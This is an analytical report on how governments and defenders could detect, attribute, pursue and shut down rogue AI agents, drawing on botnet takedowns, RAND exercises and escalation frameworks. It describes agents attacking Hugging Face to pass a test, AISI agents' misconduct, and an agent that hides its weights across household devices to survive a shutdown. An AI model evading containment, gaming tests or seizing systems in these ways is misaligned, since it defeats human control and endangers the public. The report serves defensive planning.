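Detection fails when hostile activity looks ordinary. Many malicious programs change their code each time they run, so antivirus software that looks for known code may miss them, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). AI agents may be harder still to recognise. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, expect them to vary their methods and to use the same screens and functions as authorised users. A detector then has to look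 for unusual behaviour, such as an accountant's login creating administrator passwords at night. People have to revise the detector when an agent learns to avoid it.

An alert is also useless until somebody acts on it. After the alert of 19 July 2026, OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping its tests. An agent that doubled its copies every hour would have had about 47 times as many by then.

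### Attribution

Attribution means establishing who is behind an attack. With a suspected rogue agent, investigators also have to establish whether anybody is.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which current and former officials and analysts played the president's security advisers after a fictional cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The response they wanted depended on who was responsible. If it was China, they wanted to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They did not think the government could do all of these at once. The exercises show how officials might reason, but not which response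 would work.

Investigators start from traces such as code, payments, rented machines, the choice of targets and, if they can get them, records of the agent's reasoning. They decide which further evidence to collect, judge how well each explanation fits it, and assign each explanation a probability.

Suppose investigators initially think there is a 10% chance that an agent is acting alone and a 90% chance that somebody is directing it. They find no outside instructions in its logs. They would expect this in 80% of cases where an agent acts alone and 20% of cases where somebody directs it, so the chance that it is acting alone rises to 31%. They then find it looking for information that would only help it pass a test. If they would expect this in 50% of cases where an agent acts alone and 5% of cases where somebody directs it, the chance rises to 82%.

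A government that wanted to avoid blame could tell its agent to leave these traces. An agent that received one broad order a month ago may also look as if it is acting alone. In practice, defenders need to know whether anyone can still call the agent off. They could ask the suspected operator to do so, but an operator who refuses may be hard to distinguish from one who has lost control.

The agent's developer may have better evidence than anyone else. OpenAI, for example, found the link to Hugging Face in its own agents' files. Developers that search their own records as soon as they hear of an attack could save outside investigators much work.

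A non-agentic AI such as Scientist AI would be well suited to weighing evidence, because it is meant to assign probabilities to rival explanations. People would still decide what to look for next and when the evidence is strong enough to accuse a government. They can act before they know who is responsible. Participants in RAND's exercises identified measures that made sense regardless, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

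### Pursuit

In pursuit, defenders use what they know about an opponent's machines, accounts and habits to decide where to look next and whether to block a route or keep watching it. This produces a list of places where the opponent is operating, which goes out of date as the opponent reacts.

In October 2020, Microsoft set out to disable TrickBot, a botnet, which is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. TrickBot used more than a million computers to rob bank accounts and spread ransomware, according to *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (Bajak, 2020). The infected computers took their instructions from control servers. Microsoft obtained a court order and, with its partners, disabled 62 of the 69 servers it had identified.

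The criminals responded by setting up 59 new servers. Microsoft's team had to identify each one, find the company hosting it, choose a legal method and get it switched off. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that the team did this in less than three hours, and that one hosting company acted within six minutes of hearing from the team. The criminals then tried to spread their software through another gang's network.

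As this case shows, pursuit can fail because the opponent moves somewhere the pursuers are not watching. The opponent can also leave decoys to waste their time. A scoring tool could rank places by how likely a new server is to appear there, and people could choose among them. But if a program acts on the tool's suggestions without human approval, the tool and the program together are an AI agent.

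### Takedown

A takedown disables the machines and accounts from which an attacker operates. Defenders start with the list produced during the pursuit, decide what to disable and in what order, and then list whatever is still running.

Most of the machines involved in a takedown belong to other people. In the operation against Emotet, another botnet, the FBI notified more than 20 American hosting companies and the authorities in more than 50 countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. TrickBot's operators had taken over internet routers, which internet companies had to clean without interrupting their customers' traffic. A takedown can fail if an owner does not answer, a government refuses to help, or somebody depends on a machine that defenders want to switch off.

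A scoring tool can estimate the side effects and rank the machines. Once people have approved the list, ordinary software can carry out the shutdown. Permission still has to come from the owners, however accurate the scores are.

### How many copies a takedown must remove

Suppose an agent has N copies. In each cycle their number multiplies by g, and then defenders remove a fraction r of them. The number left is N × g × (1 − r), which is smaller than N only when

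g(1 − r) < 1, or equivalently r > 1 − 1/g.

If the copies double each cycle, defenders must remove more than half of them every time to reduce their number, or more than three quarters if the copies quadruple.

If defenders remove copies only slightly faster than the copies multiply, eliminating them takes a long time. If 1,000 copies double each cycle and defenders then remove 60% of them, it takes 31 cycles for the number to fall below one. Removing 90% each cycle shortens this to five. A single large strike is not enough. If defenders remove 94% of the 1,000 copies and then stop, the remaining 60 grow back to 960 in four doublings.

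A cycle is the time defenders need for one round of finding and removing copies. If copies double every hour and a cycle takes three hours, g is 8, and defenders must remove more than 87.5% of the copies each cycle. Defenders who work faster can therefore remove a smaller share each time.

Here r is a fraction of all copies, including ones defenders have never seen. It may fall from one round to the next, because the surviving copies are likely to be the best hidden. But g also falls if the agent cannot find more computers, so identity checks at cloud companies make a takedown easier.

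### TrickBot came back within days

Microsoft's figures allow a rough test of the condition, with control servers in place of copies. By 18 October, the original 69 servers and their replacements totalled 128, so g was about 1.9, and Microsoft had to disable more than 46% of them to meet the condition. It disabled 120, or 94%, leaving eight.

The number of working servers kept falling. The security company Intel 471 could find none on 6 November, according to Duo's *Trickbot Back on the Block*. On 9 November, the company saw the operators distributing a new version of TrickBot by email.

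TrickBot returned quickly mainly because the 94% referred to servers, and its operators could rebuild using infected computers and other malware. Most of the infected computers were still infected. U.S. Cyber Command had reportedly sent them a false configuration that cut them off from their control servers, but TechTarget's *After a brief pause, Trickbot rebounds from takedown efforts* reported that the security company CrowdStrike counted only about 10,000 downloads of it, which would be about 1% of a million computers. Emotet, which police had not yet taken down, began installing TrickBot on its own victims' machines on 14 October.

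The operators were also still free and could learn from the attack. The security company Bitdefender found digital signatures on some of the new version's update messages, presumably added to stop anyone from sending another false configuration. Over the following year, Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims in 149 countries.

Microsoft's narrower aim was to keep TrickBot's operators busy until the US election on 3 November. It reported that they were concentrating on new servers rather than new attacks. This may be true of TrickBot itself, but ransomware attacks on hospitals continued in late October, and investigators found that some attackers were using BazarLoader, another program linked to the same operators.

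### Emotet stayed away for ten months

In January 2021 police and prosecutors from eight countries took control of Emotet's servers. Computers infected with Emotet regularly downloaded updates from these servers. Police replaced the update with their own file, which cut each computer off from the criminals. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers.

The police file also contained an instruction to remove Emotet on 25 April. It reached roughly a million computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*, but did not delete other malicious software that Emotet had installed.

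Nobody seems to have published what share of the botnet the police removed, but the ten quiet months that followed suggest it was very high. Emotet returned in mid-November 2021, when computers infected with TrickBot started to install it. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counted about 130,000 infected machines by March 2022, or 8% of the earlier total, and found that the number had begun to grow substantially only in January. Check Point, which measured the volume of activity rather than the number of machines, put Emotet at half or more of its former level.

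Emotet helped TrickBot return in 2020, and TrickBot helped Emotet return a year later. To keep either botnet down, defenders would have had to deal with both, and with the people who had the code. Ladutska and colleagues observe that taking a botnet down is easier than keeping it down. The same is likely true of AI agents, because a single stored copy of an agent's weights could replace both the code and the people. Defenders would have to find every stored copy or keep removing running ones indefinitely.

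The police succeeded for so long partly because Emotet's software followed the false update automatically. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board. Defenders who took over such a board might be able to mislead the agents using it, though a capable agent might notice the deception.

### Hunter/killer AI and digital vermin

People may be too slow to take down an agent that spreads around the world. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers two kinds of AI that could do this instead, but only for the most extreme case, in which a rogue AI is spreading globally and threatens an imminent catastrophe.

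Digital vermin, an idea that Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. They would have to be able to break into computers and to change themselves when the rogue AI tried to remove them. Ideally people could switch them off afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the off switch and use it first.

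Vermin would lower g in the takedown condition. If they reduced it from 4 to 2, defenders would have to remove half of the copies each cycle instead of three quarters. But the vermin would also take processing power from hospitals, banks and anyone else using the same machines.

Hunter/killer AI would instead raise r by entering the computers that the rogue AI had reached, finding it and deleting it. Vermeer says it would need advanced hacking skills, the ability to defeat an opponent that adapts, and human control. He doubts that a hunter could be both effective and controlled. A hunter with less independence than the rogue AI might lose to it, while one with the same independence might get out of control itself. Guardrails could keep the hunter in check but might also make it too weak to win.

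Vermeer also gives a reason for hope, which is that a hunter could have whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to overcome the defences of scattered devices to steal their computing power. This might make up for the constraints on the hunter, if more computing power really makes an AI more capable. The extra computing power would probably help most with work that is easy to divide, such as examining thousands of suspect machines at once. It would help less if the hunter had to wait for a person's approval or could not get into a machine at all.

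Vermeer describes both proposals as tool AI, meaning narrow models with little or no agency. But a program that breaks into computers and adapts to an opponent chooses actions nobody listed beforehand, so it is an agent by the three questions about agency. He considers both proposals highly speculative, but more likely to work than the other global measures he examines.

A more limited hunter could search only the machines whose owners invited it, as American teams do on hunt-forward missions. It would not need to break in or copy itself, and it could still use a data centre's computing power. However, it could not search machines whose owners refused.

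### Welchia, a worm that repaired computers

A program that spreads to repair computers has a precedent. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was infecting Windows machines through a known weakness. Another worm, Welchia, got in through the same weakness, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch, though the installation sometimes failed.

Welchia flooded networks with traffic as it searched for new machines. In Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, a manager at the security company Symantec complained that the worm was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Web services on 50,000 US Navy and Marine Corps computers nearly stopped, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy had finished testing the same patch and was about to install it. Officials quoted in Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003)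 gave a milder account, saying the network did not fully crash. Weaver (2003), a computer scientist, wrote to a security mailing list that the episode should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

Welchia was crude, and a better repairing program might do less damage by limiting its traffic and avoiding machines on an exclusion list. But a program that spreads more slowly removes fewer copies in each cycle. To outrun an agent that copies itself quickly, a repairing program might have to spread as aggressively as Welchia did.

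Stopping such a program is difficult too. UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* reported that Welchia would delete itself on 1 January 2004, which was too late to help the Navy the previous August. The police who removed Emotet avoided both problems because the infected computers were already fetching updates, so nothing new had to spread.

### Whether defenders need AI agents of their own

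Skilled hackers are scarce, so attackers have had to choose between studying a few valuable targets and using crude tools against thousands. Zhuo and colleagues argue that an AI agent could tailor an attack to each of thousands of targets. If each attempt costs $1 and one in 1,000 succeeds and brings in $5,000, the attacker makes an average profit of $4 per attempt.

They do not expect AI companies' safeguards to prevent this, because attackers can run open-weight models on their own machines and train away the safety behaviour. Defenders would therefore need agents that can hack, to find weaknesses before attackers do.

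Their proposal is more cautious than their paper's title suggests. The hacking agents would stay inside closed, audited test networks, and their discoveries would help train other agents that only detect, diagnose and repair. The proposal supports using AI agents to strengthen defences, but not releasing them onto the internet to hunt rogue agents. Even closed test networks carry a risk, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed.

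The opposing view is that people should make the decisions and use non-agentic AI for advice, as Bengio and colleagues propose with Scientist AI. A defending agent needs hacking skills or powerful credentials, so it could do great damage if it went rogue or an opponent took it over. A person who orders the shutdown of a hospital's server can also explain the decision and answer for it, but waiting for a person to decide delays the response.

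How much the delay matters depends on which part of the work causes it. The table assumes that an agent's copies double every hour and shows how many of them defenders would have to remove in each round under four arrangements. The two shutdown times, three hours and six minutes per machine, are illustrative and based loosely on Microsoft's experience with TrickBot.

| Who finds the copies | When owners give permission | Time to find copies | Time to shut them down | Share to remove in each round |
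|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Case by case | 10 minutes | 3 hours | More than 89% |
| AI agent | Case by case | 1 minute | 3 hours | More than 88% |
| People | In advance | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | More than 17% |
| AI agent | In advance | 1 minute | 6 minutes | More than 8% |

In this example, getting permission in advance helps far more than searching faster. An AI agent that has to wait three hours for a hosting company is hardly better than a person who has to do the same. But this assumes that people can find the copies in ten minutes. If they needed a day, the copies would double 24 times before anyone removed one, and there would be a strong case for using an AI agent in the search.

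### Evidence on speed from 2025 and 2026

Zhuo and colleagues say AI attacks could spread faster than people can respond, but they do not measure this. The best evidence comes from real incidents.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. At the peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic took about ten days to map the full operation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 averaged more than two recorded actions a minute over five days.

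No team of people could match these rates action by action, but it may not have to. Much of the delay came before anyone had made a decision. AISI, for example, took three days to notice its agents' misconduct but only an hour to stop it. Better detection would have helped, and it does not require an AI agent.

AI has also sped up defenders' work, including Hugging Face's analysis of its logs, but the outside investigators' AI agents made errors that people missed at first. Speed is therefore most useful where errors are easy to reverse.

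None of these incidents pitted attacking and defending agents against each other under equal conditions, so they do not show whether an AI defender would win. They do suggest that defenders should first speed up detection and get permission in advance, then use AI agents to pursue opponents that still move faster than people can search.

### The four tasks and the three questions

| Task | Must the defender choose unlisted actions? | Must it answer the opponent's moves? | Must it be faster than people? | Who or what could do it |
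|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Rarely | Only when the agent learns to avoid the detector | Yes, because there are too many signals to read | A scoring tool, with people checking alerts and revising the tool |
| Attribution | Yes, when deciding what evidence to seek | Sometimes, if somebody plants false traces | Rarely, because some measures make sense whoever is responsible | People, with a scoring tool to weigh the evidence |
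| Pursuit | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent moves within minutes | People with tools, or an AI agent with limited powers against a very fast opponent |
| Takedown | Rarely, if owners have agreed on a plan | Yes, if surviving copies multiply | Yes, if copies multiply faster than people can approve each shutdown | Ordinary software, acting on permission that people gave in advance |

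## Emergency response to an agent that has spread widely

A takedown removes an agent's copies machine by machine, so it fails if the copies multiply faster than defenders can find them. A government could then cut off something that every copy needs, such as network connections or electricity. This could stop even copies that nobody has found, but hospitals, banks and food suppliers need the same things, so the hardest part of such a response is doing less damage than the agent would.

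### Costly and impossible recoveries

In May 2026 Gruetzemacher proposed a framework for such emergencies that builds on the Safety Report's definition of loss of control. If regaining control is extremely costly, a government needs a plan to contain the AI system, remove it and recover. If regaining control is impossible, no such plan can help, and only work done beforehand is useful.

That earlier work can make it possible, though still damaging, to stop an agent that could not otherwise be stopped. For example, Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should stop working unless a system under human control regularly authorises them, with the rule enforced in hardware so that software cannot override it. An agent that took over thousands of robots would then lose them when the authorisation ran out.

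He divides the harmful cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accident, for example, many AI systems might compete for electricity so quickly that they exhaust the supply before anyone can intervene.

Adversarial systems, which work against human control, differ in capability and in how deeply they are embedded in infrastructure. A capable system that has just escaped still depends briefly on machines that defenders can identify, and this is presumably the easiest time to stop it. A swarm of less capable agents on cloud servers and household devices is hard to eradicate because there are so many of them. The worst case is a capable system that is already deeply embedded and has prepared for a shutdown.

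### Circuit breakers and escalation

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that operators can quickly reset. Against an adversary, he proposes a ladder of escalating measures, an idea he takes from nuclear strategy. More senior leaders must authorise each higher step, which stays in place until they are confident the threat is gone.

He sorts the measures into three classes by how much they disrupt infrastructure.

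| Class | Disruption | Against an adversary | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre or similar site | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using defensive AI | Automatic off switches, isolated test environments, compulsory human approval |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Closing networks, denying computing power, international action | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, dividing national networks |
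| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Switching off power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

OpenAI took a Class 0 measure when it stopped its tests in July 2026, because the agents were running on its own computers. A government that ordered every cloud company in a region to shut down would take a Class 1 measure.

As a rough rule, Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of containment once the incident threatens to do about as much damage as the containment would. The damage containment can do is also why he generally reserves Class 2 for human decisions. A circuit breaker that wrongly disconnects one data centre twice a year, at $1m a time, costs $2m a year. One that wrongly shuts down a country's power once in 50 years, at $500bn a time, costs an average of $10bn a year.

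He also wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that sabotaging one disconnects the systems behind it. An agent then can't stay online by disabling the breaker, but anyone who wants to cause a blackout has a reason to attack it. The rule is therefore better suited to a test network than to a hospital's.

The framework depends on telling accidents from attacks, but Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how. This can be difficult. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated and looked for new ways in, as an adversary would, but they were trying to pass a test rather than take control of anything. If agents adapt to the response, it seems sensible to treat the incident as adversarial whatever their motive, because a single disconnection may not stop them.

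### Why ending containment early restores the danger

After containing an agent, responders still have to eradicate it. Gruetzemacher calls this "threat neutralisation" and wants responders to finish it before they restore the infrastructure. If a government reconnects a network that still has intact copies on it, those copies can resume where they stopped, and the country will have gone through a shutdown that only delayed them. Even a few surviving copies could multiply again, as after an incomplete takedown.

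An agent could also prepare for the shutdown. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, it splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the news suggests that the shutdown is ending, the program reassembles the agent. The new copy would run slowly, but it could have information about why the previous attempt failed.

Responders could restart machines in a "safe mode" with limited functions and check them before reconnecting them. Hunter/killer AI might help them find the agent. The surest method is to leave the network off or replace its equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would do this unless the damage was already close to existential. Responders will also be more tempted to assume that the agent has gone the longer it stays quiet.

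### What RAND and Apollo Research add

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the earlier stages of an emergency, mainly noticing an incident and alerting the right people. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher's comparison of damage could serve as one, but officials would have to estimate the damage while the incident is still developing. Somani and colleagues also recommend regular exercises and protection for AI company employees who report problems.

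*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades incidents by severity and by how difficult they are to stop. A "deviation" does too little economic damage to count as a national-level event in the US government's risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, while "strict" loss of control means human extinction. The strict category is narrower than Gruetzemacher's impossible recoveries, which also include futures in which people survive but never regain control.

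Most of the playbook's advice applies before an incident. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where organisations use AI systems, what tools those systems have and what they may do without approval. They expect misalignment or an ordinary malfunction to cause trouble eventually, so they also want emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

### High-altitude electromagnetic pulse

If containment fails, a government might consider much more destructive measures. Vermeer examined measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. One was to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them.

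The pulse is strong only over a limited area. Its peak is about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. A weapon generally has to explode less than 100 km up to produce the full peak on the ground, and even then only about 100,000 square kilometres receive more than 75% of that peak. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses of unknown length between them for the atmosphere to recover.

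Even a strong electromagnetic pulse might not destroy the agent's computers. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the field about tenfold, and many devices already have some protection against static electricity. Data centres may be particularly well shielded. Power lines are more vulnerable because long wires pick up more energy, so the pulse could black out a country while leaving many of the agent's computers intact. The blackout would cut mains power both to the agent and to the people trying to remove it. Vermeer sees no practical way to learn how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

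The political risk may be worse. An American pulse over other countries would look to their governments like the start of a nuclear war, and they might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option. If defenders know which data centres the agent is using, cutting the power to them would do far less harm.

### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the agent from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three targets, none of which controls the whole internet.

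The part of the internet that the United States could most easily disrupt is the domain name system, which translates a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. The system relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, these servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other computers store recent answers, so most names would probably keep working for about a day after a shutdown. An agent could also avoid the system entirely by using numerical addresses.

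Networks route data to each other using the border gateway protocol, in which each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the companies that run these networks are in many countries, and nobody publishes a definitive list of them. A capable agent might also find routes through smaller networks.

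Cutting physical connections is more reliable in principle, but there are too many of them. More than 1,000 exchange points connect networks to one another, and over 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still work. Vermeer believes nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet in time to matter.

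Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still be useful, and the condition for a successful takedown supports him. If network disruption increased the time copies take to double from one hour to six, responders who need three hours per round would have to remove about 29% of the copies each round instead of 87.5%. The gain would be smaller if the disruption also slowed the responders, who would need a way to communicate without the internet.

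Any shutdown of this kind would only contain the agent, because a copy with its own weights could keep running on a disconnected computer and start spreading again once the computer was back online.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, based on the fictional Los Angeles cyberattack, also show how officials might approach shutdowns. According to Smith and colleagues, RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants. Seven were current or former senior government leaders, 10 current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

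In the first round, participants knew that similar attacks were happening abroad, but not who was responsible. They had to decide whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. The second round was set a week later. AI agents had carried out the attack on their own, spread around the world and begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

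Participants were unsure who was responsible for the attack, so they had to choose between conflicting responses. They also did not know whether another attack was coming, which made them favour more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. Together, these uncertainties could lead a government to act forcefully against the wrong opponent. Measures that made sense whoever was responsible included isolating data centres, strengthening the defences of military communications and preparing to disable dangerous drones and vehicles.

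They also wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but did not know which systems those were, so they relied on the government's general list of critical sectors. Many of the machines they wanted to switch off belonged to private companies, and some came from abroad. In the second round they wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

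Participants asked for detailed response plans, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary telephone and internet services, so officials would need a separate, secure way to communicate. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that people would destroy equipment the country needed.

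The exercise provides little evidence about how likely such an attack is, because RAND chose the scenario. But some participants had experience in the jobs they were playing, so the gaps they found in their information are worth taking seriously.

### Why shutdowns depend on resilience

Leaders are unlikely to order a shutdown they think the country cannot survive. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of causing $10tn of damage, and a shutdown has a 60% chance of preventing it. On average, the shutdown would prevent $300bn of damage. If it would cost $500bn in lost production and other harm, leaders have good reason to refuse. If better preparation reduced the cost to $200bn, the same shutdown would be worthwhile.

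Preparation therefore reduces harm both by making the shutdown less damaging and by letting leaders order it earlier. It may also deter an agent from exploiting leaders' hesitation by running on systems they are afraid to switch off, such as those of hospitals or water companies.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of a country's AI strategy. Gruetzemacher prioritises food, medicines and power, and thinks this work is politically easier than slowing AI development. His argument applies only if leaders know about the preparations and trust them. Stored food won't encourage a president to act if nobody can say how many people it would feed or for how long.

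### Recovery after a national shutdown

Recovery on this scale means repairing the damage done by both the agent and the shutdown. If the shutdown costs $20bn a day and continues during the search for copies of the agent, a search that takes 30 days instead of 10 adds $400bn.

Electricity is one of the first services to restore because water pumps, telephones and payment systems all need it. Many power stations need outside electricity to start, so after a blackout operators begin with stations that can start alone and use these to start others. They keep supply and demand in balance as they reconnect each area. After an attack by a rogue agent, they would also have to make sure that the computers controlling the grid were clean. Gruetzemacher would require two people to prove their identity in person before a power system is restarted after a physical shutdown.

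Food can run short even when farms and warehouses are undamaged, because shops and hauliers use computers to order goods, plan deliveries and take payment. A shutdown of several days could disrupt the food supply across a whole country. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher writes that no state has acted on their findings. A recovery plan would need to cover at least who gets fuel first and how shops can trade without electronic payments.

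Someone also needs the authority to make these decisions. Continuity of government means keeping lawful leadership in place when the usual leaders, buildings or communications are unavailable. Gruetzemacher doubts that existing plans would work in a nationwide crisis, though governments keep many of the details secret. A rogue agent might also give false orders, for example by imitating a minister's voice and telling a power company to reconnect too soon. Officials could verify orders with codes exchanged in person.

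Recovery should be judged on more than speed. Gruetzemacher argues that restoring services is not enough if the recovery concentrates power or leaves people unable to change course later. Emergency powers should therefore have an end date, even if the search for the agent continues.

### Which governments have plans

China has gone further than most countries in adding AI to its emergency planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee published guidelines for generative AI providers. The guidelines set four levels of severity and cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's current AI rules deal mainly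 with harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

Western rules concentrate on reporting:

- The European Union's voluntary code of practice gives AI companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.
- California has required large developers to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours since January 2026.
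- New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents.

These deadlines are long compared with the speed of recent incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained control of several clusters in under 13 hours.

Officials who receive a report also need a plan for responding to it. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, says the US has no federal plan for when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. *AI Emergency Preparedness (2024)* had already examined the federal government's ability to respond to AI threats, including loss of control. The think tank CNAS (2025) considers the government's AI Action Plan an ambitious foundation, but finds that it leaves open questions about implementation and legal authority.

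Governments have general plans for power cuts and cyberattacks, and may have secret ones for rogue AI. None appears to have published a plan specifying when it would shut down networks or electricity to stop a rogue agent, and who could give the order.

### How much agency an emergency response needs

An ordinary program can run a circuit breaker, however fast it has to act, because engineers chose its one action in advance and it does not have to respond to an opponent. A ladder of escalation measures lists only general steps, so leaders still have to choose which networks to close, when to reopen them and whom to warn, and reconsider as the rogue agent moves or hides. These choices require a decision-maker that can adapt, and there are good reasons to use people with tools rather than an AI system. A shutdown can kill people, so someone has to be accountable for it. An AI system with the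 power to order one would also be an obvious target for the rogue agent.

People may be too slow to make every decision, but they can authorise small measures in advance. A data centre could disconnect itself within seconds while leaders spend hours deciding whether to close a national network. As a possible exception, Gruetzemacher allows an extreme shutdown to go ahead by default if nobody can reach the people in charge. This would cover an agent cutting off the government, but a long communications failure could then trigger the shutdown and cause a catastrophe without any rogue agent.

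## Reducing harm across society

Food reserves and backup power make an emergency shutdown easier to survive, and they also limit the harm from an attack that nobody stops. Researchers have proposed several similar ways for a whole society to prepare for advanced AI. Most of these researchers had criminals and terrorists in mind, so it is uncertain how well their proposals would work against an agent that nobody controls.

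### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps. Somebody develops a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Much of the work on advanced AI tries to change the first two steps, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests. Bernardi and colleagues take the capability and its spread as given, and look for ways to intervene in the other three:

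- Avoidance reduces the number of dangerous uses, by making them harder or more costly.
- Defence reduces the initial harm from a dangerous use.
- Remedy reduces the wider effects of the initial harm.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can hide its staff's contact details (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and let only a few people open secret files (defence). It can also keep false documents among the real ones, so a foreign government that buys the stolen files cannot trust them (remedy).

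Avoidance includes deterrence by both denial and punishment.

The case for adaptation is largely that AI models of a given ability become cheaper to train. Training GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, cost at least $4.6m in computing, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of ability would therefore have to supervise more and more developers. Bernardi's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares adaptation to road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, partly because of seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving.

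### Gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers

Bernardi and colleagues work through three examples, one of which is loss of control. In their scenario, nobody intends harm, but companies, governments and armies give AI systems more and more decisions because the systems seem cheaper or better than people. The dangerous use is this growing reliance, and the initial harm is that AI systems make important decisions without effective human oversight. The wider effects could include wrong decisions, people who can no longer manage without the systems, and eventually a permanent loss of control.

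Suppose a government wants an AI system to decide who receives disability benefits. Avoidance would mean forbidding this until trials show the system is trustworthy, as regulators do with new medicines. As a defence, the government could require an official to approve each refusal and have auditors check decisions before they take effect. If the system still did harm, the remedy would be to take away its powers and send a report of what went wrong to other agencies that use similar systems.

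Auditing may get harder as AI systems improve, because people may need other AI systems to check the work. Bernardi and colleagues therefore also suggest investing in AI systems that do what people want even when people can't supervise them. They list this as a defence, but it is a form of alignment, which changes the AI rather than the society around it.

The example concerns what the Safety Report calls passive loss of control. An escaped agent would not submit its decisions to an auditor, and nobody could simply take away its powers. The three categories still apply, but the measures would differ. Identity checks at cloud companies would be avoidance, well-maintained software defence, and offline backups remedy.

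### The cycle of adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks from advanced AI.
2. Find possible responses and assess them.
3. Carry out the best ones and measure whether they work.

For example, pre-release tests might show that a model can find flaws in the software that controls water pumps. Water companies and the government would then compare responses, such as repairing the software, disconnecting the pumps from the internet or training staff to run them by hand. After making the changes, they would test the pumps again and look for remaining risks.

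Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to carry out this cycle, which is broader than the ability to absorb harm and recover. This capacity depends on early information, on institutions with enough money and skill, and often on cooperation between countries. Even when a risk is widely understood, societies may take decades to act, as they did with smoking.

The cycle also relies on learning from what goes wrong. This works for a series of water cuts, but not for a catastrophe that a society can't recover from.

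### Defensive acceleration

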